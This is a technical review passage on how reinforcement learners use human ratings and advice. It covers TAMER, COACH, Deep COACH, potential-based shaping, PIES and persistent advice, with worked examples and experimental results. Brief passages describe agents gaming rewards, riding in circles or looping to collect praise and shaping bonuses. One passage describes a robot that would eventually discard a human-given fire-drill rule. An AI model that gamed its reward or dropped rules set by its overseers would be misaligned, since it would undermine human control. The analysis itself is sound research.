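The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, with punishments such as scolding or a mild electric shock on one side, praise and treats on the other, and doing nothing at zero.

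Each dog made three trips, all scripted by the researchers, so the feedback did not affect what the dog did. The first two trips were bad for one group of participants, alright for another and good for a third. The third trip was alright for every group, so everyone saw the same first step. If people had rated that step purely on its merits, the groups should have given it similar ratings.

| First two trips | Third trip | Mean rating of its first step | Median | Standard deviation |
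|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright (improving) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright (degrading) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Ratings differed among the three groups on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by the rank order of their ratings (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, ratings of the improving dogs differed from those of the steady dogs and of the degrading dogs (p < 0.01 for both), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues also tested each group's ratings against zero. The improving dogs' ratings were significantly positive at the 5% level only because the test was one-sided (Z = 1.71), and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. But their main claim rests on the difference between the groups, for which the evidence is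 stronger.

The experiment measured only one step in one small grid, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. People had heard their dog described as bad, alright or good, so they may have been reacting to the label as well as to what they saw. The script may also have affected the results, because someone who had already punished the detour twice might have punished it harder out of frustration when the dog repeated it.

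### Praise that shrinks and changes sign

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three ways that animal trainers deliberately vary their feedback. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it, which saves effort and lets training fade into normal use. With differential feedback, the trainer gives stronger praise or criticism for bigger changes, so the learner can tell what matters most. With policy shaping, the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then criticises it once the learner can do better. This always gives the learner a direction to move in, even if it would take far too long to find the best behaviour by chance. (Other papers use "policy shaping" to mean building advice into the policy.)

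All three patterns follow if ratings equal the advantage, which is an action's value minus the current policy's average value in that state. Suppose a state offers three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's behaviour in other states stays the same.

| What the agent now does | Average value | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
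| Always takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always takes the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer gives the middle action +5 if the agent always takes the worst action and −5 if it always takes the best. If the agent takes the best action with probability $q$ and the worst one otherwise, the advantage of the middle action is $5 - 10q$, which turns negative once $q$ passes one half. Praise for the best action falls to zero as the agent comes to take it every time.

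The dog experiment only partly fits this model. The model predicts praise for the improving dog and criticism for the degrading one, as the researchers found. It predicts a rating of zero for the steady dog, because an action the agent always takes has no advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, but participants gave that dog −18.3 on average. They may have been judging the detour partly against the shortest path, a fixed standard, and partly against what the dog had done before.

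### What TAMER and COACH do with the same rating

TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted rating. After the trainer gives a rating $f$, it moves the prediction $\hat{H}(s,a)$ part of the way towards that number:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,f - \hat{H}(s,a)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

COACH (short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") makes no predictions. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and each rating changes them directly:

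$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. The formula comes from actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates an action's advantage, or how much better it was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. If the person's ratings match the advantage under the current policy on average, repeated updates bring the policy to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

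Suppose an agent received +5 for the middle action and +10 for the best one while it still relied on the worst. It now takes the best action 80% of the time and the worst 20%, so the average value is 8 and the trainer's feedback for the best action has fallen to +2. Under TAMER, the predicted feedback for the best action falls from 10 towards 2. Once it drops below 5, the old prediction for the middle action, the agent switches to the middle action, even though the trainer's feedback for the best action has always been positive. Under COACH, feedback of +2 makes the best action even more likely.

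COACH's own weakness is that it needs ratings of the current policy. Suppose the agent has improved until it takes the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Its average value is 9.25, and the right rating for the middle action is now −4.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, one COACH update that replays the stored +5 cuts the probability of the best action to about 82% and the average value to 8.73. An update with the correct −4.25 would raise them to about 94% and 9.52.

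MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two methods with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats every signal as reward and learns to maximize the long-run total. The simulated learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of penalty squares. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three kinds of simulated trainer.

| Simulated trainer's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
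|---|---|---|---|
| Points only for the goal and the penalty squares | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable once ratings also affected earlier actions |
| A fixed rating for each action | Failed, going in circles to collect praise | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| The advantage under the learner's current policy | Mostly floundered, with 14% of runs still doing badly after 100 attempts | Very bad at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Best of the three |

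TAMER's failures in the last row don't apply to every version of the method. The version tested was simplified, and its published update rule adds each rating to a running score, so early praise for a mediocre action persists until the trainer has given enough criticism to cancel it. The simulated trainer was also unrealistic because it could compute the advantage from the learner's exact policy. A human trainer has to infer the policy from watching the agent, and may be slow to notice a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a user study of how well people can tell whether their feedback improved an agent, notes that researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to how agents learn from people.

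### Training a robot in under two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

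Three of the behaviours were simple reactions to a pink ball. The robot learned to follow it, to approach it from afar but back away when close, and to back away when close but turn away when far. For the fourth, shuttling between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught the robot to approach and then turn away from each object separately. For the fifth, going only to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training, luring the robot there with the ball and then pressing +4.

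TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two composite ones. It also tended to forget, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching something new. The researchers blamed TAMER's use of ratings as targets, and constructed an example of the problem. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

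Suppose, using invented numbers, that TAMER predicted a rating of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. The trainer then presses the button once to confirm that staying is still right, which gives a rating of 1. Because this is below the predicted 5, a learning rate of 0.6 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.6, and driving forward now has the higher predicted rating. Under COACH, any positive rating for staying would have made the learner more likely to stay.

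The comparison favoured COACH, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, which suit COACH. TAMER also failed with the lure because it credited each press only to what the robot had done between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, so it could not have learned from the lure however it interpreted the ratings. COACH kept a fading record of past decisions, so a rating could affect earlier ones too. The weight of a past decision halved in about half a second for the +1 and −1 buttons, but in nearly four minutes for the +4 button, longer than an entire training session. One press of the +4 button could therefore reinforce the whole journey behind the ball.

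### Replaying old ratings in Deep COACH

The original COACH used hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that work from raw pixels. Training a network usually takes many more updates than a person has the patience to provide ratings for, so the new version, Deep COACH, stores its ratings and reuses them.

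Whenever the trainer gives a rating of +1 or −1, the agent saves a window of up to ten recent decisions with it. For each decision it records the state, the action and the probability the policy gave to that action at the time. At every later step it draws 16 windows at random and learns from all of them. Because the policy has changed since then, it multiplies each old decision's contribution by

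$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

This ratio corrects for the change in how likely the agent is to take the action, but Deep COACH reuses the rating itself unchanged. Suppose the policy gave the middle action from the earlier example a probability of 40% when the trainer praised it, and gives it 5% now. The ratio is 0.125, so the old praise counts for an eighth as much. It is still praise, though a trainer watching the improved agent would criticise the action. Deep COACH assumes that a rating's sign stays right after the policy changes, which conflicts with the finding that inspired COACH.

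Arumugam and colleagues also depart from the theory behind the ratio, which requires the agent to pick actions at random according to its probabilities. Their agent always takes the most likely action, because trainers find erratic behaviour hard to judge. They add a bonus for keeping the probabilities close to equal, so that a few ratings are enough to change which action is most likely. The original COACH, which lacks this bonus, sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback.

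Two of the researchers trained agents in a small room in the video game Minecraft, which they slowed down to give themselves time to react. One task was to reach a gold block, and the other was to walk clockwise round the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 ratings, helped by image-processing layers that the researchers had already trained on 10,000 pictures of the room. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but it kept stopping while walking round the room. The original COACH did badly at both tasks.

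Late in the patrol task, Deep COACH agents sometimes cut across the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues traced these lapses to small sets of replayed ratings and described them as mild catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates overwrite what a network has learned. The agents nearly always recovered after a few more updates. Outdated ratings could have contributed, but the experiment did not test this, for example by including a version that discarded ratings after a few minutes. The experiment had five runs on one task and three on the other, with trainers who knew how the algorithm worked.

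### Tired trainers and generous ones

Before 2017, several studies had reported that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. This fits the advantage model, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainers may simply have been tired. The dog experiment avoids this problem because everyone rated the same step after the same number of trips, so fatigue alone can't explain why only one group praised it.

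Fatigue is harder to rule out in the Minecraft study, where the number of ratings also fell over time. An even simpler explanation for the decline is that a trainer with a completely fixed standard will criticise less often when the agent makes fewer mistakes, and most of the early ratings in the gold-block task were criticisms of wrong actions. The number of ratings for Deep TAMER fell as well.

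Some trainers behave in a way that the advantage model can't easily explain. The advantage averages zero over the actions a policy takes, so under this model praise and criticism should balance, and an agent following the best policy should get no praise. Yet Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, summarise earlier TAMER studies in which people gave more praise than criticism, and their feedback became more positive as the robot improved. In one of those studies, 17% of participants kept praising an agent that was playing Tetris terribly.

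In a pilot study, Eggers and colleagues asked 14 people to rate recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, but participants gave more praise than criticism, at a mean ratio of 1.71 for a robot with a plain face and 2.65 for one with large, childlike eyes. The difference between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Some participants encouraged the robot aloud, and one said it "is trying his best". Such encouragement carries little information about the action, so an algorithm that treats it as advantage will strengthen whatever the robot was doing.

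### Each method suits some kinds of feedback

People may also mean different things when they press the same button, so it matters how well an algorithm works when it assumes the wrong meaning. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three kinds of feedback: rewarding the immediate result of each action, marking whether each action matches a target policy, and rating each action's advantage. Only the advantage depends on the agent's current policy.

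They found that the original COACH should do well with advantage ratings but can settle on a poor policy under the other two, because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$, the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. In their example, turning left earns delayed rewards totalling about 14, and turning right earns about 10 immediately. Turning right is better if $\gamma$ is below 0.6, but COACH turns left because it behaves as though $\gamma$ were 1. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the start of the run. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, though the policy it reaches may be only locally optimal. The proofs assume that ratings follow one of the three formulas exactly and that advantage ratings always refer to the current policy, so they don't cover replayed ones.

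TAMER works well when trainers mark actions right or wrong, but fails when they reward only immediate results, because it never adds up later rewards. Its behaviour is unclear when trainers give advantage ratings. Shah and colleagues found that TAMER performed poorly in a 10-by-10 grid, but they interpreted the 2017 simulation as a case where it did well. The median run in that simulation did do well, but 29% of runs never improved.

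The two papers' conclusions about Q-learning also seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues argue that it learns the target policy from right-or-wrong ratings, but in the 2017 grid, a Q-learning agent that received a fixed rating for each action went in circles. The results probably differ because Shah and colleagues consider an agent that can collect approval forever, whereas reaching the goal in the 2017 grid ended the run. An agent trying to maximize total approval therefore did better there by never reaching the goal.

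Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the way people give feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can change it. Developers therefore can't study it once and assume the findings will always hold. Zhang and colleagues suggest algorithms that learn what a person's ratings mean during training. The Advise algorithm allows for mistaken labels, but not for differences in what labels mean.

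### Recent evidence on shifting standards

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change an agent's reward during training, cites the 2017 experiment for the claim that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's present ability. That claim is broad, given that the evidence comes from one step of a scripted task. The review is more careful about other signals and doesn't assume that all signals measured relative to current behaviour work the same way.

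In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for shifting standards in a much larger dataset. Fifty people used ratings to guide agents in three games, spending five minutes on bowling and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration early on but penalise it later because they then expect the agent to head for its goal. They plotted short pieces of behaviour so that similar ones were close together, and found that neighbouring pieces often had very different ratings, although this pattern was weaker in bowling.

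These plots show that ratings were inconsistent, but not when people gave them. A trainer whose standard rose steadily and one who moved the slider carelessly could produce the same plot. Checking whether ratings of similar behaviour fell as the agent improved would be more informative.

Ji and Chen propose a remedy that makes sense in either case, which is to compare each rating only with others from the same five seconds instead of treating it as meaningful on its own. Each five-second window holds ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. The higher-rated behaviour in a pair counts as preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these comparisons.

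The advantage example shows why this can help. For two actions in the same state, the average value cancels out:

$$A(s,a_1) - A(s,a_2) = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

The middle action's advantage is 5 points higher than the worst action's in every row of the earlier table, even though the middle action's rating falls from +5 to −5. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because an agent passes through different states in five seconds and the average value may differ between them. $Q$ can also change if the agent behaves differently later in the task.

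Ji and Chen used the resulting reward model to continue training after the person had left. When the trainer's feedback was good, this model did better than one fitted to the raw ratings. For less reliable trainers, they combined the votes of all the evaluators' models on each pair and trained a new reward model on the result. In the more complex games, agents trained this way outperformed those trained on a detailed reward designed by experts.

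## Experiments in which agents phase out advice

TAMER and COACH learn from the trainer alone. When the environment also gives a reward, an agent can follow advice while it knows little and rely on its own experience later. As the agent follows advice less, outdated advice does less harm. The difficulty is using advice early without changing what the agent ultimately learns.

### When a bonus replaces the goal

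Reward shaping, which turns advice into extra reward, can help an agent that would otherwise earn reward only at the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used it to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They gave a bonus for riding towards the goal but set no penalty for riding away from it, and the agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. A bonus for following advice can have the same effect, as with the Q-learning agents that went in circles to collect praise.

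To make circling pointless, the bonuses round any closed loop must add up to zero. Take $\gamma = 1$, so that later rewards count in full. If every loop adds up to zero, the total bonus between two states is the same by every route, because any two routes followed by the same way back make two loops. Each state $s$ can then have a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, equal to the total bonus on the way there from some fixed starting state. The bonus for a single step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Potential works like height: a walker who ends where she began has gone up exactly as far as she has gone down. Round a loop of three states,

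$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)] = 0$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. The agent would gain a point for every metre it moved towards the goal and lose one for every metre it moved away, so riding in a full circle would earn it nothing.

When later rewards count for less, the bonus needs the discount factor as well:

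$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this bonus never changes which policy is optimal, a property called policy invariance. Along any path from a state $s_0$, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first survives:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,[\,\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\,] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

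The total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, as long as the final state has a potential of zero in tasks that end. The values of all actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can lead to a worse policy in some environment, so a developer who knows nothing about the environment has no other safe choice.

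Potential-based advice also fades without a schedule. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. The advice therefore amounts to a first guess, such as a robot's higher initial estimates for places near the office, which experience then overwrites.

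### Turning ordinary advice into a potential

Supervisors usually think in terms of actions, such as "turn right here", rather than potentials. Researchers had extended the method to cover actions, with the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action. These bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs from one action to another, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it compares actions.

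Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, point out that specifying advice as potentials is awkward for the adviser. Suppose she assigns a potential of 1 to turning right at one junction and 0 to everything else. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonus for turning right is $0 - 1 = -1$, which penalizes the action she recommended. To produce the bonus she intended, she would have to set potentials for whatever comes next, which would require knowing how the environment works.

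Their solution, dynamic potential-based advice, lets her state any reward $R^E(s,a)$ she likes and has the agent learn the potential. After every step, the agent updates

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\,[\,-R^E(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\,]$$

where $\beta$ is a learning rate. Once the estimates settle, the bracket averages zero, so the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ averages $R^E(s,a)$, the reward she asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed policy invariance. If every potential starts at zero, they argued, the agent has nothing to add back and can simply take the action with the highest learned value.

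The experiments covered two tasks, with 50 runs of 100 episodes on each. In one, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the adviser rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this reward as a plain bonus got worse over time because it found a loop in which it could keep collecting the bonus. An agent that received it as dynamic potential-based advice learned much faster than one without advice.

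The other task was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, here for up to 10,000 steps. The adviser rewarded pushing the cart the way the pole was leaning. In the last tenth of training, the agent that phased out advice kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 steps, compared with 5,115 without advice and 9,511 with the plain bonus. Those figures use the best discount factor for each method. With a factor of 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662 steps when advice was phased out, 5,115 without advice and 6,357 with the plain bonus. The plain bonus did less harm here than in the grid because an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps the pole up. The advice was good in both tasks, so neither tested whether an agent could recover from bad advice.

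### The flaw in the proof

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the claim of policy invariance was wrong. Harutyunyan was one of the co-authors. The 2015 proof added up the bonuses from the very first step of training, when the potential was $\Phi_0$, and concluded that they came to $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, which is zero. But the agent chooses actions at every later time $t$ as well, and from then on the bonuses add up to

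$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,[\,\gamma\,\Phi_{t+k+1} - \Phi_{t+k}\,] = -\Phi_t(s,a)$$

By that time, the potential is no longer zero. The agent therefore has to add back the current $\Phi_t(s,a)$. Otherwise, the advice can permanently change which action the agent prefers.

The 2015 result about averages points to the same problem. If the bonus comes to equal the adviser's reward on average, an agent that adds nothing back has the same incentives as one that receives a plain bonus. Such an agent still avoided the loop in the 2015 grid, perhaps because the potentials hadn't settled within 100 episodes.

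Behboudian and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The original version didn't settle on the best route even when the researchers made the agent explore more, but the corrected version did. When they switched to an adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

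The slowdown occurs because the potentials change between when the agent computes its bonuses and when it corrects for them. Suppose a recommended action's potential was −0.5 when the agent computed its bonuses, which raised the action's learned value by 0.5. The adviser has kept rewarding the action, so its potential has since fallen to −0.8. When the agent adds this potential to the learned value, the result is 0.3 below the action's true value. Good advice therefore discourages the recommended action until the potentials settle, and by then the agent needs the advice less.

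### Advice with a falling weight

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps advice out of the reward. The agent learns one set of values, $Q$, from the environment's reward alone, and another, $\Phi$, from the adviser's. (In this version, $\Phi$ adds up the adviser's reward itself instead of its negative.) The two meet only when the agent chooses an action, by taking the one with the highest

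$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode, so after $C$ episodes the advice has no influence. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner, and it finds the optimal policy under the usual conditions, which include trying every action often enough.

Suppose the agent has learned that going right is worth 1.0 and going left 0.8, and the advice adds a bonus of 0.5 to left. Left then scores $0.8 + 0.5\xi$, which is more than 1.0 as long as the weight $\xi$ is above 0.4. With $C = 5$, the weight is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in successive episodes. The agent therefore goes left for three episodes, is indifferent in the fourth and goes right from the fifth onwards. If the bonus were a permanent part of the reward, left would be worth 1.3 and the agent would keep going left.

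In this example, any weight below 0.4 is low enough. But if left were worth 0.95, the agent would keep following the advice until the weight dropped below 0.1. A developer who doesn't know how close the true values are has to let the weight fall to zero.

| Method | Good advice | Bad advice (four-square grid, 50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic potential-based advice | Faster than no advice in the 20-by-20 grid (50 runs) and cart-pole (30 runs) | Didn't settle on the best route |
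| Corrected version | Slower than no advice in the four-square grid (50 runs) | Found the best route |
| PIES | Faster than no advice in the 20-by-20 grid (50 runs) and cart-pole (30 runs), with little gain in the four-square grid (50 runs) | Found the best route |

PIES was the only one of the three to pass both tests. However, the evidence on bad advice comes from a task so small that an agent solves it without help within a few episodes. In a larger task, misleading advice could keep an agent away from the goal for most of the schedule, and the proof shows only that the agent will recover afterwards.

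Another objection to the schedule is that choosing $C$ requires knowing how good the advice is. Behboudian and colleagues tried four values for each task and reported the best. The best value in the four-square grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, while it was 100 in the larger grid and 200 in cart-pole. With $C = 50$, the agent in the left-or-right example follows the advice for 30 episodes instead of three, so at 0.2 points per episode it loses 6 points instead of 0.6. A small $C$ would waste good advice. A developer who knew in advance that the advice was bad would not use it at all.

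### Comparing the adviser with the learner

Satsangi and Behboudian, two of the researchers behind PIES, raised this objection. Their paper *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the schedule with a choice before each episode. The agent follows either its own policy or one that maximizes the adviser's reward, then records the episode's total reward from the environment. This makes the choice a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine by playing them.

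Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average reward stays the same. A learner's returns rise with practice, so a method that compares past averages can reject it too early. Satsangi and Behboudian demonstrate this with one option whose average reward stays at 0.5 and another whose reward starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 each time the agent picks it, up to 0.95. The agent has to pick the rising option about 100 times before the average of its past rewards passes 0.5. A standard rule that nearly always picks the option with the higher past average stayed with the constant one.

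They propose three rules that give the learner more time. Lazy PIES follows the adviser and the learner equally often until the learner's average return exceeds the adviser's, then drops the adviser permanently. It never drops the learner, so bad advice can't keep the learner from reaching the optimal policy, but a few unlucky episodes can make Lazy PIES drop a good adviser.

Racing PIES and UCB-PIES (for "upper confidence bound") forecast returns instead of relying on past averages. Each fits a small neural network to the returns so far, constrained so that the forecast can never fall, and computes an optimistic estimate for the remaining episodes. Racing PIES drops the adviser once the optimistic estimate for her is below a cautious estimate for the learner. In each episode, UCB-PIES follows whichever of the two has the higher optimistic estimate. In the slot-machine test, UCB-PIES found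 the better option whether the rising one stopped at 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95.

Advice is hardest to judge when it helps at first but leads to a second-rate result. In another 20-by-20 grid, an agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal or 5 for reaching a nearer exit, and lost 0.1 for each step. The adviser rewarded moves towards the exit. An agent that followed her earned about 3 points per episode, while the best route to the goal earned about 96. But an untrained agent that wandered until the limit of 2,000 steps scored −200, so following the adviser looked much better at the start. Under the standard rule, the agent kept following her. Under UCB-PIES, it found the best route almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and under Racing PIES it took longer.

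When the adviser in this grid rewarded moves towards the goal, all three rules beat learning without advice. Lazy PIES phased out her advice almost at once when she rewarded moves in the opposite direction, while the other two rules slowed learning slightly. Satsangi and Behboudian also used a trained neural network as the adviser in cart-pole and in the video game Pong, where the agent learned from raw pixels. All three rules sped up learning in cart-pole, UCB-PIES the most. UCB-PIES was the only rule they tried on Pong, where the agent using it also needed fewer episodes than one without advice.

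The forecasts doubtfully assume that following the adviser has no effect on the learner's own returns, although good advice speeds up learning through that effect. They also assume, again doubtfully, that returns never fall. If the building's managers close the atrium, the delivery robot's returns will fall, and if the robot stopped taking advice from its supervisor months earlier, the supervisor can no longer tell it about the detour. PIES has the same limitation once its weight reaches zero.

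Judging whole episodes is also crude, because a supervisor may know one floor of the building well and another badly. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest that future work make the choice at every step. Other methods estimate how often an adviser is right.

### Storing advice and reusing it less often

The methods so far assume that the adviser's reward is available for every action, but a person can comment on only a few steps. Many agents also discard each comment after using it once. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) use what they call persistence, storing the advice so that the agent can reuse it whenever it returns to the same state.

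Stored praise brings back the bicycle problem, because the agent can collect it repeatedly without further human input. An agent that always follows stored recommendations never tries the alternatives, so one wrong recommendation can permanently keep it from the optimal policy. Bignold and colleagues argue that an agent could identify wrong recommendations only if it already knew the solution, so they phase out all stored advice, good and bad.

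The agents phase out advice using probabilistic policy reuse, a technique from 2006. An agent always carries out a new recommendation immediately. If it gets none but has an old one for its current state, it initially follows the old one with a probability of 80% and otherwise chooses its own action. This probability falls by 5% after each episode. If the 5% means five percentage points, the probability reaches zero after 16 episodes.

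Probabilistic policy reuse depends less than PIES on what the agent has learned. Under PIES, a bonus of 0.5 isn't enough to make the agent choose an action it has found to be 10 points worse than another. The agent still takes that action 80% of the time in the first episode under probabilistic policy reuse, because the size of the difference doesn't affect the choice.

Bignold and colleagues ran 100 experiments per agent on mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They used simulated advisers, one of which matched the action advice people had given in an earlier trial, advising on 47% of steps with 95% accuracy. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 400 states, and the adviser gave no further advice on a state while the agent had advice stored for it. If the adviser eventually covered all 400 states, about 20 of the stored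 recommendations would be wrong and would never be corrected. An agent that discards the advice for one of those states is more likely to get a correct recommendation the next time it visits.

Despite this, persistent advice substantially improved performance and required fewer interactions with the adviser. Bignold and colleagues also let advisers state rules that apply to many states at once, such as "turn right if there is an obstacle on the left". The rules worked about as well as advice for single states and required far fewer interactions.

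The rules also let people correct old advice, provided they are there to notice the problem. When the adviser disagrees with what the agent is about to do, the agent shows her the situation in which she gave the earlier advice. She says what is different now, and the agent stores her answer as an exception. A supervisor who once told the robot to use the atrium could add "unless the doors are shut" without withdrawing the original rule.

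### Generalizing to similar states in robot tasks

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table of advice stored for individual states would be of little use. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) therefore groups states with similar readings into clusters and stores advice for each cluster. The probability of reusing advice again starts at 80%, but it falls by 5% per step instead of per episode.

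Nguyen and colleagues tested this on cart-pole, with five runs of 500 episodes for each adviser. When the adviser had the accuracy and availability seen in the human trial, the agent that stored advice reached its final performance about 100 episodes earlier than one that discarded it. When the adviser was half as accurate and half as available, both agents did worse than one with no advice, and many runs never learned the task. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an accuracy of 23.7%, but their description of the advisers gives that figure as how often this adviser offered advice. Its advice was right 47.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance in a task with two actions.

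The other task used a simulated household robot that had to cross a room without hitting anything. It chose whether to drive straight, turn left or turn right based on an overhead image of the room. It earned 1,000 points for reaching the target, lost 100 for a collision, which also sent it back to the start, and lost 0.1 for each turn. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the adviser based on the human trial. Both advised robots did better than one without advice, and the one that stored advice finished learning slightly earlier than the one that didn't. The adviser gave advice on about 47% of steps in both cases, so storing it didn't save the adviser any time here.

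These gains are modest, and the clusters were very broad. Nguyen and colleagues used three for cart-pole and four for the robot, so a recommendation for one position of the pole could apply to a third of all situations. They acknowledge that the agents remembered advice for only a few steps, and that keeping it longer with so few clusters could fill the memory with wrong recommendations. The follow-up, *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), also concludes that the accuracy of the generalization strongly affects how fast the agent learns and whether it succeeds. The advisers in both robot tasks were programs that made random mistakes, whereas a person who misunderstands the task may give the same wrong advice every time.

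### What the environment's reward has to supply

All these methods need a reward from the environment that can override the advice. PIES falls back on values learned from that reward, and its bandit version uses the reward to compare returns. An agent with stored advice needs the reward to learn its own policy before the advice fades. Standard RLHF has no such reward, so a language model would have nothing left to learn from if developers phased out the human judgements.

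The reward also has to include everything that matters. The delivery robot's reward counts only distance, so obeying a rule against crossing the atrium during fire drills adds 60 metres to each trip without earning any reward in return. Under a policy-invariant method, the robot will eventually discard the rule as it would any other mistaken advice and cross the atrium during drills.

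## Experiments in which agents estimate how far to trust advice

An agent that phases out all advice on a schedule loses good advice along with bad, and one that chooses between adviser and learner by comparing their returns has to judge the adviser as a whole. An agent can instead keep using advice and weight it according to how likely it is to be right. It then has to estimate how reliable the adviser is and notice if that changes.

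### From approvals to a probability

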